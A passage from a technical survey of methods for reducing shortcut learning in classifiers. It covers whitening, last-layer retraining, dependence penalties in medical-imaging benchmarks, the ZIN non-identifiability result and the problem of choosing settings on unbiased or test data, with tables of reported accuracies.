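| ShortcutProbe | None | 90.8 | 83.4 | 74.3 |
| CHORD | None | 93.1 | 89.1 | 75.3 |
| Cross-projection | Validation, to choose a version | 90.8 | 91.8 | – |

CHORD does about as well as DFR without using cue labels. But like NSF, it uses the validation set for everything after ordinary training, so the same doubt about Waterbirds applies. It also needs the frozen features to contain the signal, and suitable additional networks may be hard to find in specialised fields. On CivilComments, CHORD scored 80.5%, compared with 70.1% for DFR and 69.9% for Group DRO. This ten-point lead is surprising because the other two methods have more information, and the scores may use different definitions of the groups.

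### Whitening the features

A last layer can also favour the cue simply because the cue varies more. Training usually includes a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If the cue feature has a variance of 25 and the signal feature a variance of 1, the cue needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the score, which costs a twenty-fifth of the penalty. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, remove this advantage by *whitening* the features before fitting a new last layer. Whitening centres the features, removes the correlations between them and rescales every direction to a variance of 1. Without it, the penalty amounts to

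$$\tau\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the classifier's weight on direction $j$ after rescaling, $\lambda_j$ is that direction's original variance and $\tau$ sets the strength. Whitening makes every $\lambda_j$ equal to 1. It requires no cue labels and no knowledge of what the cue is.

It removes the cue's advantage in scale, but the cue still helps predict the label. Holstege and colleagues derive the resulting weights for a model with one signal, one cue and many noise features. Suppose the cue matches the label 90% of the time. By their formula, the signal influences the score 46 times as much as the cue if both are measured with little noise (a standard deviation of 0.1). If the standard deviation is 1, the ratio falls to 1.7, because a classifier gains more from also using the cue when the signal is noisy.

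On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over a new last layer fitted to the original features. The validation set had the same skew as the training set, with only 13 waterbirds on land among 1,199 pictures, so it wasn't an unbiased reference. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA.

On MultiNLI, where the cue is negation, whitening made the classifier rely on directions with less variance, as intended, but didn't significantly change its worst-group accuracy. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that a model may need it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The word "not" often changes the correct answer, so removing negation entirely would remove some of the signal. Combining whitening with DFR improved results on Waterbirds but not significantly on the other two datasets.

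### Training a fresh last layer on biased data

Most of these methods measure success by the final answers, but someone may later reuse the features for a new classifier. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests this case by taking networks trained to recognise blond hair on CelebA, freezing everything except the last layer and training a new last layer on the original biased data.

A network trained with Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% with its own last layer but 40.7% with a newly trained one, almost the same as the 40.0% for an ordinarily trained network. The features still contained the useful signal, since new last layers trained on balanced data reached roughly 79% to 84% on all the networks tested. Although Group DRO had updated the whole network, its features gave a new classifier almost no protection against the cue.

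Deng and colleagues then added a penalty on the features during training. For each class, it measures the squared distance between the average features of men and women:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y=1}^{C}\frac{\lVert\mu_{y,\text{men}}-\mu_{y,\text{women}}\rVert^2}{d},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $d$ is the number of features and each $\mu$ is a group's average. This is a weak form of conditional independence, because equal averages don't imply equal distributions, and it requires gender labels. With the penalty, the Group DRO network scored 88.0% with its own last layer and 64.1% with the fresh one.

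The penalty made gender harder to detect in the new features but did not remove it. A linear probe identified gender correctly 92.5% of the time without the penalty and 72.2% with it, compared with about 60% for always answering "woman". The penalty also made related information harder to recover. Probe accuracy for lipstick fell from 88.4% to 67.8%, which could matter to anyone reusing the network for another task.

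A version of the penalty that only makes the direction between the two classes orthogonal to the direction between men and women was much less effective than matching the averages within each class. In a single run with otherwise ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% with this version, 61.1% with matched averages, and 38.3% with no penalty. Making the two directions orthogonal leaves other differences between men and women in the features, and a new last layer can use them.

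Removing a cue from the output is therefore enough if the last layer will stay fixed, but a later classifier trained on the same features may still learn the cue. The debiased language models that made word overlap easier to extract carry the same risk. Making the cue harder to detect doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Deng and colleagues added the penalty to the ordinary training stage of DFR, the gender probe's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 67.5%, a larger drop than with Group DRO. But a fresh biased last layer improved only from 42.2% to 44.4%.

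The protection also mostly disappears if the whole network continues to train. After 30 more passes of ordinary training on the biased data, the Group DRO network's worst-group accuracy fell to 42.6% without the penalty and 44.4% with it. The penalty made a large difference only for DFR, which ended at 43.7% without it and 63.5% with it, though the 63.5% result varied widely between runs.

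## Independent comparisons and the unbiased data the methods need

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, with datasets, baselines and settings they chose. The ReBias rerun showed how much a gain can depend on a weak baseline. A few studies have run several methods under the same conditions and report less favourable results. They also draw attention to the unbiased data that many methods use to choose settings.

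### Medical images with a recorded cue

Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared three methods on two datasets. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, added a fourth method and a third dataset. The tasks are:

- Digits: tell 0–4 from 5–9. The cue is whether the strokes are thin or thick.
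- Chest X-rays: detect fluid around the lungs. The cue is the patient's sex.
- Retinal scans (2026 only): detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The cue is an artificial filter that removes some of the fine detail.

In the main experiments, the cue matches the label in 95% of the training images. In an "inverted" test set, the cue points to the wrong label 95% of the time.

The network reduces each picture to four numbers. Two of them, $z_1$, feed a classifier for the label. The other two, $z_2$, feed a classifier for the cue, which acts as the biased model. A penalty then discourages dependence between $z_1$ and $z_2$. One version uses distance correlation, which compares distances between pairs of pictures much as HSIC compares similarities. Another uses mutual information, estimated by a small network $T$ that learns to distinguish true pairs $(z_1,z_2)$ from pairs that combine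 two different pictures:

$$I(z_1;z_2)\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{p(z_1,z_2)}[T]-\log \mathbb{E}_{p(z_1)p(z_2)}[e^{T}].$$

The 2026 study also tests maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Adversarial training uses gradient reversal to make the cue hard to predict from the full set of features, without splitting them. The simplest alternative is rebalancing, which repeats examples with rare combinations of label and cue until the label and cue are unrelated.

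On the inverted X-rays in the 2024 study, ordinary training had an AUC of 45.8, slightly worse than guessing. Distance correlation reached 53.4, adversarial training 67.4, rebalancing 79.8 and mutual information 87.7. The next table gives the 2026 results. The first three columns of figures are AUCs on inverted data. The last three show how accurately a simple classifier could recover the cue from $z_1$ on balanced data, where 50% is ideal.

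| Training | Digits, AUC | X-rays, AUC | Retina, AUC | Digits, cue | X-rays, cue | Retina, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 | 46 | 74 | 80 | 85 | 84 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 84 | 67 | 80 |
| Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 93 | 59 | 69 | 76 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 96 | 72 | 92 | 55 | 61 | 65 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 64 | 76 | 77 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 | 85 | 98 | 52 | 54 | 55 |
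| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 | 48 | 52 | 53 |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 97 | 84 | 97 | 52 | 50 | 54 |
| MMD | 91 | 49 | 82 | 72 | 82 | 88 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 97 | 77 | 93 | 98 | 60 | 96 |

Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine rebalancing with a dependence penalty. Distance correlation with rebalancing has the highest or joint-highest AUC on every dataset, but it beats rebalancing alone by only one point on digits and X-rays. On retinal scans it leads by eight points, although the standard deviation for rebalancing alone is nine. Mutual information did about as well without rebalancing. The penalties' clearer benefit is in the features. Rebalancing alone left the cue easy to recover from them, which matters if someone later trains a new classifier on those features.

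Distance correlation gained 36 points on X-rays when combined with rebalancing. This is probably because rebalancing removes the correlation that makes marginal independence costly.

The mutual information penalty worked without rebalancing, but it can't have made the two halves independent on the skewed data. In the 2024 digit experiment, the label classifier was 93.5% accurate on validation data with the same 95% correlation, and the cue classifier was 99.7% accurate. Full marginal independence would have limited the label classifier to about 55%, by the earlier bound of $1.5-r$. On balanced data, the cue could be recovered from $z_1$ only 48.9% of the time, so the features behaved roughly as conditional independence requires, even though the penalty targeted marginal independence. A low penalty also doesn't guarantee independence, because the estimate is only a lower bound on the true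 mutual information.

The benefit depends on how strong the correlation is. Müller and Berens varied it from about 70% to 98%. On digits, no method helped much up to 85%, most gained 5 to 10 points at 95%, and the best gained 25 to 30 points at 98%. On retinal scans, gains appeared around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On X-rays, several methods already helped between 70% and 85%. The digit results resemble those of the ReBias rerun, where the gain disappeared at weaker correlations.

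These benchmarks are not entirely neutral, because Fay had already proposed the mutual-information penalty for medical imaging, and Müller and Berens had used distance correlation in earlier work on retinal images. The 2024 study may also have put rebalancing at a disadvantage. It repeated the rare pictures before splitting the data into training and validation sets, so copies of one picture could end up in both. Mutual information beat rebalancing by 8 points on X-rays in that study and by only 1 point in 2026, though the networks also differed. Mutual information is also slow to train, taking 501 minutes on digits, compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing and 1 for rebalancing alone.

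### A discrepancy term that does not measure independence

MMD with rebalancing left the cue 98% recoverable on digits and 96% on retinal scans, more than ordinary training did. Müller and Berens suggest that kernel measures may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. Their formula points to a simpler explanation. Up to sampling error, the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[k(z_1,z_1')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z_2,z_2')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z_1,z_2')],$$

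where $k$ is a Gaussian kernel and a prime marks the features of a different picture. This measures whether $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same distribution, and says nothing about whether they are independent.

Suppose $z_1$ is 1 for half of the pictures and −1 for the rest. If $z_2$ is an exact copy of $z_1$, all three averages are equal and the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero if $z_2$ is an unrelated coin flip with the same two values. If the coin flip's values are 2 and −2 instead, the penalty is positive, although the two variables are still independent. The printed estimate gives an exact copy a slightly lower score than an independent variable with the same distribution, because its last sum includes each picture's comparison with itself.

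Minimising this term makes the two halves of the features look alike, which may be why the cue leaked into $z_1$. A valid version would compare true pairs $(z_1,z_2)$ with pairs whose halves come from different pictures, as HSIC does. The MMD penalty for reward models is also sound, because it compares the same score across different lengths. The poor results in this benchmark are therefore not evidence against kernel measures of dependence.

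### Several cues at once

The medical benchmarks each have one known cue. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) tested seven methods on a harder digit dataset, also called Biased MNIST but different from the one used for ReBias. Each picture is a three-by-three grid with the digit in one cell. Seven cues each match the digit in 70% of the training images. They include the digit's colour, its position, the background texture and distracting shapes in other cells.

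Every method used the same network on a given dataset, and settings were chosen by unbiased validation accuracy. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent. On the digits, methods that use cue labels received one cue at a time, and the figures are averages over the seven cues. GQA is a dataset of questions about pictures.

| Method | Cue labels | CelebA | Digits, seven cues | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
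| Ordinary training | No | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Reweighting rare groups | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| Gradient reversal | Yes | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Penalty on the size of the scores | No | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

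RUBi and gradient reversal are closest to the methods in this family. RUBi gained 7 points on CelebA, which has one cue, but lost 3 on the digits and 21 on GQA. Gradient reversal didn't beat ordinary training on any dataset. Reweighting, Group DRO and RUBi reduced the network's reliance on the labelled cue but not on the other six.

Even with all seven cues labelled, every method that used the labels scored below ordinary training. With ten values for each cue, there are ten million combinations, and most have no training examples, so methods that compare groups lack the data they need. ReBias and HEX were not in the comparison, but a biased model that captures only texture would also miss cues such as position.

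The network's architecture affected which cues it used. The original network hardly used the digit's position, and its accuracy differed by 2 to 9 points between examples where position matched the digit and examples where it didn't. Adding layers that make position easier to read widened the gaps to between 11 and 26 points. Changing the architecture can therefore create a bias that the biased model was not designed to capture.

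### Penalties that work only in linear models

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested penalties on a model's weights. These penalties are simpler than dependence penalties, but the experiments show how a result for linear models can fail for other models.

They divided the useful inputs into known features $C_1$ and $C_2$, which the L1 and L2 penalties leave alone, and unknown features $U_1$ and $U_2$, which can't be told apart from the shortcut $S$ in advance. The label was

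$$Y=4C_1-\tfrac12 C_2+U_1+2U_2.$$

When $S$ was a combination of the known features, all the penalties worked in a linear model, because using those features incurred no penalty. In a second test, $S$ was $-\tfrac12C_2+U_1+2U_2$, so the training labels also satisfied $Y=4C_1+S$. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute weights on the unknown features and the shortcut. It favours the shortcut model, because the penalty is 3 for the correct model and 1 for the shortcut model, or about 2.3 after rescaling $S$ to a variance of 1.

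The penalty failed even in the easy case when the model was a small neural network with ten units in its first layer. Hong and colleagues suggest that depth weakens the penalty. One likely reason is that they penalised only the first layer, so later layers could compensate for its small weights with larger ones. Later layers could not get around a penalty on the outputs in this way. Still, ReBias and CMID also rest on proofs for linear models, so experiments are needed to show that they work in deep networks.

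The only penalty that worked in every linear test is inversely proportional to each input's estimated causal effect, so it is largest for inputs with little effect. Hong and colleagues set these effects by hand, at 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other input, which amounts to specifying in advance which input is the shortcut.

### Two explanations for the same data

In the earlier case, the signal and the cue were impossible to tell apart because they matched perfectly in training. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that the two can remain indistinguishable even with plenty of bias-conflicting examples.

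Their example mixes equal amounts of data from two sources. Each picture has a shape and a colour, and both predict a yes-or-no label imperfectly. In one scenario, shape is the signal and agrees with the label 75% of the time in both sources, while colour agrees 80% in the first and 90% in the second. In the other, colour is the signal and agrees 85% of the time in both sources, while shape agrees 80% in the first and 70% in the second. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which each feature agrees with the label.

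| Data | Both agree | Only shape | Only colour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is the signal, source 1 | 60.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| Shape is the signal, source 2 | 67.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Colour is the signal, source 1 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| Colour is the signal, source 2 | 59.5 | 10.5 | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Sources mixed, in either world | 63.75 | 11.25 | 21.25 | 3.75 |

The mixed data are identical in the two worlds, so any algorithm given only them must produce the same result in both. Collecting more mixed data would not help. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar alternative explanation exists for any distribution of inputs and labels.

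They tested this with coloured digits. Either shape or colour was the signal, and the other was a cue that was right only 10% of the time in the test set. Nam and colleagues' reweighting method scored 21.2% when shape was the signal and 74.2% when colour was. EIIL, which uses a biased model to divide the data into artificial sources, scored 67.2% and 17.8%, apparently because it treated shape as the signal both times. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every source, scored 66.4% and 84.7%. It was the only method that did well in both cases, and it was given the source of each picture.

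The same argument applies to CMID, which did well on a similar dataset where shape was the signal. If colour were the signal, CMID's simple model would probably learn it first, and the penalty would push the main model away from it.

The theorem doesn't make these methods useless. A method can work if its assumption about the cue is true, but the assumption has to come from outside the data. Lin and colleagues recommend using extra information that is often available, such as the time or place of each recording. Their method uses it to divide the examples into $K$ groups and adds the penalty

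$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the feature extractor, $R_k$ is the loss in group $k$, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all groups and $\omega_k$ is one fitted to group $k$ alone. If the features include a cue whose reliability varies, the separate classifiers do better and the penalty is positive. The method searches for the grouping that makes the penalty largest, then trains the features to reduce it. It fails if the extra information is unrelated to how the cue's reliability changes.

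### Choosing settings on unbiased data

A method that trains without unbiased data may still use such data to choose a penalty weight or a stopping point. Skewed validation data are a poor substitute. In the ReBias rerun at a correlation of 0.997, Chakraborty and Das found that all four networks scored 100% on skewed validation images, while their unbiased accuracies ranged from 10% to 62%. In the 2024 X-ray benchmark, selecting on skewed validation data would have favoured ordinary training (AUC 98.5) over mutual information (93.8).

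Shrestha and colleagues measured how much the choice of validation data matters. They scored candidate networks with

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}},$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the data and $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ is the accuracy on that group. Setting $\alpha=1$ keeps the natural proportions, 0 weights all groups equally and −1 favours rare groups. Suppose 90% of examples are bias-aligned. One network scores 99% on these and 60% on the rest, while another scores 92% and 85%. The first wins at $\alpha=1$, by 95.1% to 91.3%, and the second wins at $\alpha=0$, by 88.5% to 79.5%.

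On CelebA, the accuracy of reweighting, Group DRO and RUBi on blond men varied widely with $\alpha$. Gradient reversal and invariant risk minimisation varied least, but they didn't improve on ordinary training. Learning from Failure's published default setting gave 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy on everyone else, and Shrestha and colleagues had to retune it. They note that the original paper doesn't explain how its authors selected their models.

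In *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) train an ordinary network, group its features into clusters and treat the clusters as guessed cue labels. They then train a second network to give similar features to pictures that share a class label but not a cluster, and dissimilar features to pictures that share a cluster. They call the method fully unsupervised because it needs no cue labels or knowledge of the cue, but they are unusually open about assuming an unbiased validation set.

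For the coloured digits, that validation set contains 30% of the original training images, or about 18,000 labelled digits whose colours are unrelated to their labels. Barbano and colleagues use it to choose the two penalty weights and to fit the clusters. Their best unbiased accuracy at a correlation of 0.999 is 55.3%. An ordinary network trained on unbiased digits scored 99.2% in their experiments, so one trained on the 18,000 validation digits would almost certainly have done far better than their method. For CelebA, they built the validation set by drawing equal numbers of images from each combination of label and gender, which requires gender labels.

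Unbiased validation data are also needed to detect when the penalty is harmful. When Barbano and colleagues replaced the guessed cue labels with the true class labels, the search reduced the harmful penalty's weight to nearly zero and accuracy stayed at 72%. Accuracy also depends on how long the network that supplies the clusters is trained. At a correlation of 0.995, clusters from a network trained for 10 passes gave 92.9%, compared with 74.4% after 80 passes.

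### Tuning to a known shift

Choosing settings on the test set is worse, because a method can then adapt to one particular change in the data. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found that almost all methods for VQA-CP, the dataset used to test RUBi and Learned-Mixin, had settings chosen on the test set. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and the common answers in its training set tend to be rare in its test set.

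To show how easy this is to exploit, they built a guesser that ignores the picture and uses only the first few words of the question. It picks answers at random, favouring those that were rare for that type of question in training. It scored 83.3% on yes-or-no questions and 49.3% on questions about numbers. Learned-Mixin with its penalty scored 72.6% and 31.1%, and RUBi did worse on both. On all other questions, the guesser was almost never right.

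They also trained a real model with a simple penalty, which pairs each question with a random picture and discourages the model from giving the original answer. The penalty weight that was best for the whole test set raised accuracy from 38.8% to 55.4%, above every published method in their comparison. But on 8,000 questions held out from the training set, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. Researchers usually check for such losses by retraining on VQA v2, where accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 57.2% because the answers are more balanced and the penalty has less to reverse.

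A smaller weight gave a more believable improvement. It raised accuracy on the other questions, which are hard to guess, from 44.0% to 46.0%, and lowered held-out accuracy to 59.3%. Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend judging methods only on the hard-to-guess questions, where RUBi did not improve accuracy.

### What each method uses

Some methods avoid unbiased validation data. Bahng and colleagues kept both of ReBias's weights at 1 throughout. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (Ragonesi, 2020) selects the model that best fits the training data while its features have the least mutual information with the cue, which requires cue labels but no validation data.

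The next table lists the outside information that the main methods rely on. "Skewed" means that the validation data have the same correlation as the training data.

| Method | Source of the biased model | Form of independence | Reference in training | Reference in selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEX | Texture descriptor | No linear relation within a batch | Knowledge that the cue is texture | Skewed validation data in the face experiment |
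| ReBias | Network that sees small patches | Marginal (HSIC) | Knowledge that the cue is local | None for the penalty weights |
| Reimers and colleagues' penalties | None, uses the recorded cue | Within each class | Cue labels | Unbiased validation data |
| CMID | Simple network | Within each class | Assumption that the cue is simpler | Validation data with cue labels |
| Division | Classifier that uses only the cue | Assumed within each class | Cue labels or data that isolate the cue | No penalty weight to choose |
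| Learned-Mixin | Frozen model of the cue | None guaranteed | Knowledge of the cue | Test data for its penalty |
| Gradient penalty | Other networks trained alongside | Different input gradients | None | Labelled test data |
| D-BAT | Ordinary network | Disagreement on unlabelled pictures | Unlabelled pictures that separate cue and signal | Unbiased validation data for constructed datasets |
| DivDis | Another head of the network | Marginal, on target pictures | Unlabelled target pictures | A few target labels |
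| Cross-projection | Branch trained on a guessed cue | Removal of the other branch's directions | Cue guessed with an image generator | Validation data with cue labels |
| Split features in the medical benchmarks | Half of the network's features | Marginal | Cue labels | Skewed validation data |
| Barbano and colleagues' method | Clusters in an ordinary network | Dissimilar features for a shared cluster | Clusters fitted to unbiased data | Unbiased validation data |

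HEX and ReBias use the least unbiased data, but only because Wang and colleagues (HEX) and Bahng and colleagues (ReBias) already knew what kind of cue to expect. Teney and colleagues train without unbiased reference data but need it for model selection, and Xu and colleagues need it to obtain the principal classifier.

These differences make it hard to compare published accuracies. A fairer test would give every method the same unbiased examples and let the baseline train on them, for instance by fitting a new last layer, as DFR does. If a method can't beat that baseline, its users would do better to train on their validation data.
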